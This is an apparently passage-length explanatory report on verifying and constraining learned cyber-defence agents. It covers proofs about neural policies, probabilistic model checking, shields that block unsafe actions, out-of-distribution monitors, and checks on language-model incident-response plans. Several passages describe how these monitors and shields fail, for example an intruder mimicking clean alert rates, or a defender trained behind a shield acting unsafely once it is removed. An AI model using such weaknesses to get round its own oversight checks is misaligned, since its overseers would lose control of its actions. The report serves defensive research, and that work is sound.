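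The conversion also requires a policy with a finite set of modes. A recurrent defender's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so a developer would first have to group the memory's possible values into modes. The grouped version would be another surrogate, and its rare disagreements with the original network would need the same scrutiny as a tree's disagreements.

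## What can be proved about a learned defender?

A proof covers every situation in a stated set, including ones nobody thought of, whereas a test or a comparison between a surrogate and its network covers only the situations someone tried. How useful a proof is depends on the set and the kind of property proved.

Whether a defender obeys the rule "never isolate a server when alerts are low" depends only on its neural network, so anyone with the trained weights can check it over a whole range of inputs without knowing anything about attackers. Checking that "a compromised server is isolated within ten steps" also requires a model of how the attacker moves, when the sensors raise alerts and what each action does, because the defender's actions change what it observes next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the first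 kind of property step-wise and the second multi-step, and describes the step-wise tools as much more mature.

A defender can have the first kind of property without the second. A proof that a policy always orders a Restore after certain alerts would not prove that the machine gets restored, because some commands in CAGE-4 are discarded, as Rice and colleagues found.

### Following a range of inputs through the network

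Take a defender with two inputs and one hidden unit. The input x measures recent alerts, and y, which is never negative, measures recent maintenance work that could explain them. The hidden unit computes

h = max(0, 2x − y)

and the defender isolates the server if h exceeds 0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero in this way is a very common operation in neural networks, known as a ReLU.

Suppose "low alerts" means that x is at most 0.2. Then 2x is at most 0.4, and subtracting y cannot raise it, so h is at most 0.4. This is below the threshold, so the defender does not isolate for any such input, even though there are infinitely many of them. If x can be as high as 0.3, the upper limit on h rises to 0.6, which is above the threshold. The input x = 0.3, y = 0 reaches this limit, so it is a counterexample, and a developer can investigate why the defender isolates there.

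Bound propagation does the same calculation layer by layer in a larger network. Its limits are often too loose because simple versions treat the hidden units as independent. Suppose a defender isolates when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5, and both units equal x, which lies between 0 and 1. The difference is always zero, but the separate limits allow h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the tool can't rule out isolation. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 rules it out, because the limits within each half allow a difference of at most 0.5. More advanced tools also track how units depend on shared inputs, which reduces the need for splitting. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially with network size.

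Marzari and colleagues compare current verification tools on small control policies, including ones that balance a pole or land a spacecraft. All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks, and the tools check whether a limited amount of sensor noise can change the action. Tools based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers, but exact solvers are still a good choice for finding counterexamples.

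Some newer tools map the region of inputs where a policy misbehaves. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole region. A sampling method, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A developer could use RF-ProVe's map to decide where to retrain a defender, but not to certify the inputs outside it, because the map misses almost a tenth of the unsafe region.

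### A verified defender for power grids

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, made an early attempt to verify a learned security defender. They trained it to protect an electricity grid against attacks such as switching thousands of hijacked heaters on and off together, falsifying power readings, and taking over circuit breakers. The defender observes generator frequencies, power flows and the output of anomaly detectors, and responds by disconnecting customers or reducing generation.

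The policy that Maiti and Dey checked is a feed-forward ReLU network, which has no memory. They represented the possible observations, with frequencies of up to 80 Hz, as a geometric set and used a tool called NNV to compute how each layer transforms that set. Wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, the method split the set in two. It then checked whether the set of possible outputs overlapped an unsafe set. The check took 20 minutes.

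The check could produce counterexamples when the safe range was 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, the range the defender had trained to maintain. Maiti and Dey then widened the range to 58 to 62 Hz, and the defender passed. They chose the wider range because frequencies outside it damage customers' equipment, which is what the attacks aim to do. Staying within this range is still a weaker property than the one the defender failed.

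A more serious problem is that the check contains no model of the grid. The network outputs commands, such as how much load to disconnect, but the unsafe set consists of grid frequencies. Relating the two requires equations for how the grid responds, and the published algorithm has no such step. The proof can therefore establish at most a property of the network's outputs, although Maiti and Dey take it to show that the defender always keeps the frequency within the wider range.

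The evidence about frequency comes from Maiti and Dey's simulations of three standard grid models. In the simulated attacks, the defender prevented equipment damage and the traditional protection schemes did not. These results are useful, but they are test results rather than proofs. Maiti and Dey also trained the defender on one attack at a time, and they name combined attacks as a limitation.

### Properties over repeated decisions

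One can sometimes prove a property of many successive decisions with only a minimal model of the environment. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so for learned controllers of computer systems. One controller, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is a sliding window of statistics on its most recent decisions. At each step, a new entry enters the window and the oldest drops out.

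Two natural requirements are that Aurora never slows down when conditions are excellent and that it eventually speeds up if they stay excellent. Searching all runs of up to k steps can find violations but can't exclude later ones. Amir and colleagues therefore use k-induction, which looks for a violating sequence of k steps that may start from any state, including states the system might never reach. If there is no such sequence, no run of any length violates the requirement. If one exists but starts from a state that may be unreachable, the result is inconclusive and the search has to continue with a larger k.

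A version of the one-server example shows why a window helps. Suppose the defender's input is a window of the last three readings, and the claim is that the defender will isolate the server by the third alert in a row. After three alerts in a row, the window holds three alerts, whatever happened earlier. Running the neural network on that single input shows whether the claim holds for every possible history. This works only because the window excludes earlier readings, which may still affect a recurrent memory.

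### Adding a model of the attacker

Most properties of the whole loop involve chance, since a sensor may miss an intruder and a policy may choose its actions at random. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of a stated event in a model of the system. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies it to trained PPO policies. Beginning at the starting state, the method computes the policy's probability for each action and follows every action whose probability is above zero, then repeats this for each new state until none are left. Weighting the model's transition probabilities by these action probabilities gives a Markov chain, in which every step has a fixed probability. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of the event.

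Suppose a defender without memory isolates the server at 40% of alerts, chosen at random, and otherwise waits. A compromised server has an alert rate of 0.6, so its chance of being isolated is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, at each step and 1 − 0.76<sup>10</sup>, or 93.6%, within ten steps. For a clean server, which has an alert rate of 0.1, the chance within ten steps is 33.5%.

Following only the most probable action is quicker, but it can give the wrong answer. In the example, the most probable response to an alert is to wait, so this shortcut would wrongly show that the defender never isolates anything. Gross and Spieker found that in Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full method gave 1. The shortcut would be unreliable for KEEP, which also draws its actions at random.

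The method only has to query the policy, so it works for a neural network of any size. The number of reachable states limits it. The full check of Crazy Climber covered 40,960 states in 22 minutes, while the shortcut explored 8,192 states in about two and a half minutes. The method also requires a policy without memory.

Model checking can also make removal tests more precise. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time from a trained medical policy and recalculates the patient's probability of survival in the model. The result has no sampling error, unlike a comparison of average scores. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

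A calculation of this kind holds only for the attacker in the model. The overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes an alternative for security, in which the model leaves the attacker's choices open and the checker finds the worst case over all of them. Suppose the intruder in the one-server example can choose, at each step, to raise alerts no more often than a clean server does. In the worst case, the intruder always does this, and the guaranteed chance of isolation within ten steps falls from 93.6% to 33.5%. This figure is much more useful to someone who expects the attacker to adapt, although it still covers only the choices the modeller included.

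### Proofs about extracted programs

Another approach is to extract a simple program from the neural network and prove something about the program. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a network trained to keep a pendulum upright. Their method searches for a short program that acts much like the network and avoids unsafe states. If η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity, the program it found applies the correction

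−12.05η − 5.87ω

The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can't leave. In the pendulum example, the system starts within 20 degrees of upright, with a similarly small velocity, and becomes unsafe at 90 degrees. A solver looks for a formula that describes a suitable set. If the solver fails to find one, the method uses the failure to look for a better program and tries again.

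A similar argument works for a rule that isolates the server at its second alert. The invariant is that a server still connected has raised at most one alert. This is true at the start. If a connected server with one alert raises another, the rule isolates it, so the invariant remains true at every later step. Therefore, no server stays connected after two alerts, however long the defender runs, and the proof doesn't require listing the possible histories.

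Zhu and colleagues warn that such a proof does not apply to the original network, which may act differently from the program. An organisation can run the program instead, or use it to override the network's unsafe actions. In both cases, the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is correct.

There are also fewer absolute properties to prove about network defence than about a pendulum. In CAGE-2, the attacker has a permanent foothold, so "no machine is ever compromised" is false for every possible defender. Provable claims would have to be about the defender's own actions or the probability of a bad outcome.

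### When the policy has a memory

The verified grid defender and the policies that Gross and Spieker checked have no memory, but a defender working from noisy alerts usually needs it. A defender with memory may respond to the same alert by isolating the server after one history of readings but not after another, so a proof has to cover histories as well as current readings.

For a policy with few memory modes, this means exploring every reachable pair of a true state and a mode. In the one-server example, the two-mode defender waits after the first alert and isolates the server at the second. The two server conditions and two modes make four pairs, plus the outcome in which the server has been isolated. The model checker tracks the server's true condition even though the defender can't see it.

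| Defender | Isolates a compromised server within ten steps | Isolates a clean server within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, isolates at 40% of alerts | 93.6% | 33.5% |
| Two modes, isolates at the second alert | 99.8% | 26.4% |

The defender with memory is better on both measures. But against the stealthy intruder, who raises alerts only as often as a clean server does, its chance of isolating a compromised server is also 26.4%, lower than the 33.5% for the defender without memory.

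Checking a given controller in this way is much easier than finding the best one. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use this fact to get verified policies for fairly large problems in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a recurrent network with PPO and record its decisions. They then fit a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values, convert it to an explicit controller, and use Storm to calculate the controller's value.

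The largest single problem, which involves a drone, has about 520,000 states. The recurrent networks reached the goal with a probability of about 0.61, estimated by simulation. The extracted controllers had only three modes and a calculated probability of about 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the controller from a leading POMDP solver. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took between 2 and 8 minutes. The approach did worse than the solver on a smaller problem with 11,000 states, where the solver could make better use of having the full model.

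The calculated value applies to the controller, not to the recurrent network it came from, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller. In these tests, the controller usually performed almost as well as the network, but on some harder problems it did much worse because it had too little memory.

Hudák and colleagues also look for controllers that work across a set of models. In a version of the drone problem with 3,200 variants, their controllers had a probability of about 0.59 in the worst variant, compared with about 0.01 for an earlier method. For network defence, the variants could be different attackers and layouts, although nobody can list every attacker in advance.

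### Verifying a recurrent network directly

Verifying the recurrent network itself is harder. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes one early approach, which copies the network for each time step and connects the copies into one long network without loops. Standard tools can check the resulting network, but only for a fixed number of steps, and the approach had trouble scaling in experiments.

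Bound propagation can instead allow the memory to take any value within certain limits, but most combinations of values may be impossible. Suppose one memory unit counts alerts and another counts quiet steps. After five steps, each count lies between 0 and 5, which allows 36 combinations, but only the six that add up to five are possible. A tool that considers all 36 could report a fault that occurs only when both counts are 5, which can't happen after five steps.

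*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a method called RNN-ProVe. The method records the memories that occur during training and trains a classifier to recognise which memories are possible in a given situation. It then draws memories at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and measures how often the policy misbehaves with the rest. The table shows results for agents that must cross a grid without hitting obstacles.

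| Grid and memory size | All memories, possible or not | Exact calculation with the classifier | RNN-ProVe, a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, 4 units | 23.9% | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s |
| 8 × 8, 8 units | 21.2% | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s |
| 16 × 16, 12 units | 4.9% | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s |

Counting memory states that cannot occur made the policy for the smallest grid look about 17 times as faulty as it was. Exact calculation became impractical at 12 memory units, and a recurrent defender may well have 64 or more.

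RNN-ProVe gives an estimate with an error margin but does not prove that faults are absent. For the largest grid, the margin is 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. Cutting the sampling part of the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures. It also weights each possible memory equally when calculating the percentages, even if some occur much more often than others in operation.

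For security, the classifier is the weakest part. It learns from histories that arose in training, and the stated margin depends on the classifier being as accurate on the sampled memories as on its validation data. A new attacker could produce alert patterns, and therefore memories, that the classifier would wrongly reject as impossible. The verification would then leave out the histories that should most worry an operator.

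Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies and teams of agents as open problems. CAGE-4 involves both when its defenders have memory. Checking each agent separately is enough for a property such as "no agent isolates a machine without an alert", but not for one that depends on how the agents coordinate. Their survey's table of tools also includes none for graph networks, which KEEP uses for its policies.

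### How close the proofs come to CAGE

Nobody appears to have published a proof about a trained CAGE defender, either for the neural network alone or for the whole loop. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) presents an older cyber-defence agent that uses a constraint solver to check its decisions against safety requirements as it makes them. These checks don't prove what the trained policy would do without the solver.

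*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026), the closest recent work, proves something about the computer network rather than a learned defender. It treats defence as a game in which attacker and defender take turns. Its method starts with the set of positions that violate a safety requirement, then repeatedly adds any position where the attacker has a move into the set and any position where all the defender's moves lead into it. When no more positions can be added, a safe defence exists from every position outside the set and from none inside it.

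All five network configurations tested had a safe defence from the starting position. Yet when attacker and defender both learned to play within the rules, an average of 80.7% of machines stayed clean in one layout and only 22.7% in another, although the two had nearly identical structural measures. A certificate of this kind therefore establishes that the defender can always avoid the forbidden outcome, but most machines may still end up in a bad state. In the game, both sides also see everything and the result of every action is certain, so it leaves out the noisy alerts that make CAGE-2 difficult.

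Some checks on a CAGE-2 defender look feasible now. If a policy acts only on the latest observation, a developer could run the neural network on all 360 million or so observations in Le and Stadler's model, which would take six minutes at a million per second. This would answer any question about how the policy responds to a single observation, without computing bounds. Exploring the whole loop between policy and environment is infeasible, because the same model has about 10<sup>39</sup> states and the largest check by Gross and Spieker covered about 41,000.

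Statistical model checking, which Mazouni and colleagues also describe, is the practical option for the whole loop. It runs the policy many times in a simulator and calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure. If a defender completed 1,000 independent CAGE-2 episodes without a disruption of the operational server, its chance of a disruption per episode would be at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.003% would take about 100,000 episodes without a disruption. The method works for policies with memory and for any number of states, but the bound applies only to the simulated network and the attackers in those episodes.

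## How can a bad response be stopped before it is carried out?

Proofs made before deployment cover only the networks and attackers in the model, so a defender may still propose a harmful response when it encounters a network or attacker outside the model. An automatic check that runs beside the defender can block such a response before it takes effect. The check doesn't have to interpret the neural network, because it evaluates only the proposed action. It needs its own information, which may be a list of what an attacker could do, statistics about alerts, or a record of normal behaviour.

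### Actions that are safe in every possible state

A shield removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. If the defender could see the true state, the shield could look up which actions are safe in it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles hidden states by keeping a list of every state that is still possible. This list, called the belief support, is the belief without its probabilities.

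After each action and observation, the shield computes which states could follow from those on the list and removes any that could not have produced the observation. It then allows an action only if the defender will still have a way to avoid every forbidden state, whatever it observes next.

The shield needs a list of possible transitions but no probabilities or rewards. If the rule only forbids certain states, the list may safely include transitions that never happen. The guarantee fails if the list omits a real transition, such as one made possible by an exploit nobody knew about.

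Carr and colleagues tested shields in six grid worlds, with tasks such as steering a robot past hidden traps. The table gives the average number of episodes, out of 5,000, with a safety violation for agents trained with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
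| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that suddenly lost their shield had never experienced the results of the actions it removed. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a defender trained behind a shield will stay safe if the shield fails or someone switches it off.

Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds for models of 37 to 5,976 states. This is done before deployment, so at run time the shield only has to update its list and look up the allowed actions. However, the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of machines. Eight machines that are each clean or compromised have 256 joint states, which gives about 10<sup>77</sup> possible lists. A solver doesn't have to examine each list separately, but the growth still limits the method to small models.

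*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into overlapping parts and computes a shield for each. An action goes ahead only if every part's shield allows it. For a maze with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. For a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the separate shields took 4,601 seconds to compute, while the computation of a single shield did not finish within 100,000. Agents with separate shields still had no violations, but they reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield.

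The sizes listed in the paper don't support its claim that the solvable problems are two orders of magnitude larger than before. The largest model that a single shield could handle had 10,368 states, and 49,235 is only about five times that. The real gain may be greater, because one further task was too large for the full model to be built. Even so, a network of 16 machines, each either clean or compromised, would have more than 49,235 states. People also chose the splits by hand. Security zones would be a natural way to split a computer network, but nobody appears to have tested that.

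### Why zero risk fails with noisy alerts

In the one-server example, the list of possible states never gets shorter, because clean servers sometimes raise alerts and compromised ones are sometimes quiet. If a rule forbids leaving a compromised server connected, the shield has to isolate the server before the first alert, even though 98 in every 100 servers are clean at that point. If another rule also forbids isolating a clean server, the shield has to block every action.

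Zero-risk shields can still enforce rules about facts the defender knows for certain, such as which machines it has taken offline. One such rule is "Never isolate both copies of the login service at once."

When a compromise is hidden, a shield needs a limit on risk. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least λ times the best chance available. In the one-server example, isolating always avoids the loss of 5, and waiting avoids it with probability 1 − b. With λ at 0.8, the shield allows waiting until b reaches 0.2, the threshold that minimises expected cost. A limit chosen without regard to costs can make the defence worse. With λ at 0.95, the limit on b is 0.05, so the shield forces isolation after a single alert, when isolating has an expected cost of 1 and waiting has an expected cost of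 0.55.

The belief b also depends on estimated alert rates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use a range for each rate instead of a single figure. Their shield starts from a rule for which actions would be safe if the true state were visible. It allows an action only if, under every belief consistent with the ranges and the history, the probability that the rule would allow that action meets a set minimum.

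Suppose the data show only that a clean server's alert rate is between 0.05 and 0.15, and a compromised server's is between 0.5 and 0.7. After one alert, b could be anywhere from 0.064 to 0.222. The upper end is above the limit of 0.2, so the shield blocks waiting.

| What the agent has observed | Belief b | Zero-risk shield | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% | Limit of 20%, uncertain rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
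| Nothing yet | 0.02 | Isolate | May wait | May wait | May wait |
| A quiet step, then an alert | 0.052 | Isolate | Isolate | May wait | May wait |
| One alert | 0.109 | Isolate | Isolate | May wait | Isolate |
| Two alerts | 0.424 | Isolate | Isolate | Isolate | Isolate |

More data would narrow the ranges and make the shield less restrictive. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee covers a limited number of steps and requires an exact model of how the state changes. It also requires the true rates to lie within the ranges, which their method ensures with a chosen confidence if the data are representative. If an intruder learned to trigger alerts only as often as a clean server does, the alert rate would fall outside the range of 0.5 to 0.7, and the shield would allow waiting when it shouldn't.

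The shield has to solve optimisation problems at every step to track the range of beliefs. In tests on four small control tasks, the guaranteed version was practical for the smaller models but not the largest. A version that samples beliefs could handle larger models, but without the same guarantee.

### Risk that builds up over many decisions

Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. If every decision adds an independent 1% risk of losing the operational server, the risk over 100 decisions is about 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

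An example from security shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a network will face one of two incidents, each with probability one-half, and the limit on the risk of losing the server is 50%. A risky response always loses the server. A defender that would use it in only one of the incidents is within the limit, but one that would use it in both is certain to lose the server. The shield observes only the incident that happens, so it has no information about what the defender would have done in the other one.

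A shield therefore has to be based on an assumption about the incidents that didn't happen. Under a worst-case assumption, the total risk stays within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments such a shield allowed no more actions than one that permits no risk. Under a best-case assumption, the shield blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and gives a much weaker guarantee. A compromise is to build a set of permitted responses from past cases, adding each response only if the total risk stays within the limit. This kept the guarantee and allowed considerably more actions, but it can require many recorded cases. All these results assume that the shield has access to the true state.

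*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. When no action meets its risk limit, the shield allows any action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fallback. Its worst-case estimates come from logged data, which would suit a defender that can't experiment on a live network. The fallback is sensible, since a defender always has to do something, but the limit stops applying in the most dangerous situations, so an operator would want to be notified whenever that happens.

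### Fixed rules for the defender's actions

Some requirements can be checked without knowing where the attacker is. In 2021, Dutta and colleagues built an agent that uses detectors to monitor a simulated network of 100 or 200 devices. Before each action, a constraint solver checks that the detectors' expected energy use is within its limit and that every device keeps a minimum number of detectors. If an action fails the check, the agent receives a penalty and chooses again within the same time step. The trained agent defeated the simulated attackers in 99% of cases, and its rewards were 17% to 70% higher with the check than without it.

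The agent checks its other constraints, including the limit on losses from reimaging clean devices, only after acting. It can't know beforehand which devices are clean, so it can learn from this check but can't use it to prevent the damage. Dutta and colleagues also point out that checking every requirement in advance may take too long for a real-time response. They don't report how long the solver takes. An operational version would need a limit on retries and a default action in case every proposal fails.

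The causal model in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 system is a more recent, similar constraint that limits responses to steps that follow from the evidence so far. Both kinds of rule can stop an unjustified disruptive action, but they are much less useful against a harmful failure to act. In the one-server example, waiting after two alerts disrupts nothing and would pass most such rules, but has an expected cost of 2.12.

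### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can check whether the current situation resembles the defender's training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes a monitor for the behaviour-tree defender for CAGE-2 that works almost like a lookup table. The developers ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each scripted attacker and recorded every transition, meaning an observation, the defender's action and the next observation. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a transition is not in the record.

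Collecting the data took about 27 hours for each attacker, and training the monitor took about 4 minutes. The researchers then ran it against the same attackers for 1,000 new episodes each.

| How rare a transition must be to raise an alarm | Episodes with an alarm, Meander | Episodes with an alarm, B-line |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | 15 | 1 |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 782 |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

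The record holds a million transitions for each attacker, so the second setting raises an alarm for any transition that occurred fewer than ten times. Nearly every episode contains a transition that rare, so the only usable setting of those tested is the one that raises an alarm for transitions never recorded. If a step took 30 seconds, 15 alarms in 1,000 episodes would be roughly one false alarm every two days.

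When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The defender then automatically restored the affected machine and changed to its B-line policy one step later. The monitor then found few or no further unfamiliar transitions. When the defender changed its policy without the Restore, the network continued into unfamiliar states.

Samaddar and colleagues also removed the B-line policy and its records, which made B-line an unknown attacker. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but raised many more alarms per episode because the defender had no suitable policy to change to. They say they aim to hand such situations to experts, but the system they tested responds to each alarm with another Restore. Each Restore interrupts a service, so an attacker might be able to cause disruption just by behaving strangely.

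These results come from a simulator with one fixed network. In CAGE-4, the layout changes in every episode, so almost every observation would probably be missing from a table of exact observations and count as unfamiliar.

The monitor also measures how unfamiliar a transition is, which may be only weakly related to how dangerous it is. In the one-server example, the only readings are an alert and a quiet step, both familiar, so the monitor would never flag a transition. This would hold even if a software update tripled the false-alarm rate or an intruder triggered alerts only as often as a clean server does. Counting alerts over 100 steps would catch the update, because the usual count would rise from about 10 to 30, but it would not catch the intruder.

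### Checking plans from a language model

A language model can write a response plan from security logs without a simulator of the network, but it may include steps that sound reasonable and achieve nothing. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, define such steps using a value function. They divide recovery into six stages:

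- containing the attack
- assessing its extent
- preserving evidence
- removing the attacker
- hardening the system
- restoring services

The value of a situation is the expected number of actions until all six are complete. An action that leaves that number unchanged, such as patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist, is useless, or "hallucinated".

A security team can easily understand "about five actions left", but the number doesn't measure how disruptive those actions are or how long they take. Blocking one address and disconnecting a whole company each count as one action, and five actions could take an hour or a week.

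The true value is unknown during an incident, so the language model estimates it. At each step it proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery for each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters for this and tested it on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The model needed 13.46 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. Without the simulations, its average rose to 20.87.

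Hammar and colleagues prove that the lookahead always rejects useless actions if at least one candidate is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The accuracy requirement is strict. If recovery takes at most 10 actions on average from any stage, and every useful action saves at least one, the prediction error has to be below 0.0045 on a scale from 0 to 2. They acknowledge that their experiments probably didn't fully meet the conditions.

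Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, add a check that can reject all the candidates. The system calculates a consistency score from the predicted recovery times after each of the three candidates:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × variance of the predictions)

If the score is 0.9 or lower, the system does not act. It gets feedback on its preferred action from an expert or a test copy of the network, adds the feedback to the prompt and tries again.

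This threshold is very strict. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 actions give a score of 0.55, and 10, 11 and 11 give 0.82, so whole-number predictions pass only if all three are equal. A low score can also result from a real difference between the candidates rather than confusion. If one action would lead to recovery in 6 steps and the other two in 12, the system would reject all three. This may help explain why 1.13 of the 2.24 feedback requests it made on average were unnecessary.

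With this check, the average recovery took 12.02 actions, 26% fewer than with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest reduction against the three comparison models was 30%. All three date from 2025, and newer models might do better. The published set-up doesn't mention giving them feedback, so part of the improvement may come from the extra information. Comparing the system with and without the check gives more direct evidence of the check's effect. The probability of a useless action was 0.02 with it and 0.06 without it.

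Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the system's preferred action was known to be useless, and set the check's threshold to guarantee that a similar set would pass at most 5% of the time. The method needs at least 19 such sets for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit, and it never acts if it has fewer.

The guarantee holds only if the new incident comes from the same distribution as the examples, and an attacker with a new technique could easily violate that condition. It also covers only one set of candidates at a time, so if the system made three independent useless proposals in a row, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 14%.

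More than 5% of the actions carried out can also be useless even if the check passes at most 5% of useless proposals. Suppose 20% of proposals are useless and 5% of those pass. If half the useful proposals pass, 2.4% of the actions carried out are useless. If the check is so strict that only a tenth of the useful ones pass, the share rises to 11%. An operator would therefore need to know how often the check rejects useful proposals as well as how often it accepts useless ones.

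Simulating the candidates one after another takes time in proportion to their number, but running the simulations in parallel on several processors can keep the time nearly constant. The recovery figures count only actions, so they exclude this time and the wait for feedback. The 2025 paper recommends that in most cases a person validate the proposed actions before they are carried out, which would add further delay.

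## How can checks and human approval avoid delaying the response?

Waiting for a person to approve a response makes sense when a mistaken response would do more harm than an intruder could do in the meantime. An organisation can avoid much of the wait by settling slow questions before an incident, and by letting the defender take reversible steps and reviewing them afterwards.

### How fast intruders move and people decide

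Most figures on attack speed come from companies that sell faster response. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move to another system, which it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one intrusion.

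If breakout times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 29 minutes, an intruder would have moved laterally within 15 minutes in about 40% of cases and within 2 minutes in about 7%. Breakout time is measured from first access, not from the first alert, so the defender has less time than these figures suggest.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another. According to Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from over 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is so short because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that triage at human speed is obsolete, but the figure doesn't show how soon the second group uses those tools. Mandiant's median "dwell time", the time an intruder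 goes undetected, was 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. A 15-minute review makes little difference to an intrusion that has already lasted four months, but the first alert seldom shows which kind of intruder has arrived.

People are slow mainly because they have so many alerts to deal with. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that handles alerts.) A survey by the vendor Vectra AI found nearly 3,000 alerts a day, with 63% unhandled. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("An AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), notes that the survey's figures come from respondents' answers, not system logs.

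The judgement itself can be quick. Security analysts took about two minutes per suspicious email in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). (The published table is labelled in seconds, but its totals make sense only in minutes.) At that rate, 3,000 alerts a day would take 100 hours of work. Public figures for how long an approval takes are hard to find, so the waits used below, 2 minutes for a reviewer who is ready and 15 minutes for one who is busy, are assumptions.

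### When waiting costs more than acting

Suppose the server in the running example causes harm of 0.2 a minute if it is compromised, and isolating it by mistake causes harm of 1. A reviewer who is always right will answer after T minutes. The defender can isolate the server now or leave it connected until then.

Isolating now costs 1 if the server is clean, so the expected cost is 1 − b, where b is again the believed probability of compromise. Waiting costs 0.2T if the server is compromised, so the expected cost is 0.2Tb. A compromised server ends up isolated under both plans, so the loss of its service is the same in each and drops out of the comparison. Writing c for the cost of a wrongful isolation and h for the harm per minute, acting at once is better when

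b > c / (c + hT)

| Wait for the reviewer | Act at once above this belief, if a wrongful isolation costs 1 | The same, if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 60 minutes | 0.08 | 0.01 |

After two alerts, b is 0.424. Isolating at once has an expected loss of 0.58, compared with 1.27 for waiting 15 minutes for a reviewer and 0.17 for waiting 2 minutes. The same evidence therefore justifies isolating at once when the reviewer is busy, but asking first when the reviewer is free. After one alert, b is 0.109, and even a 15-minute wait is better, with an expected loss of 0.33 compared with 0.89 for isolating at once.

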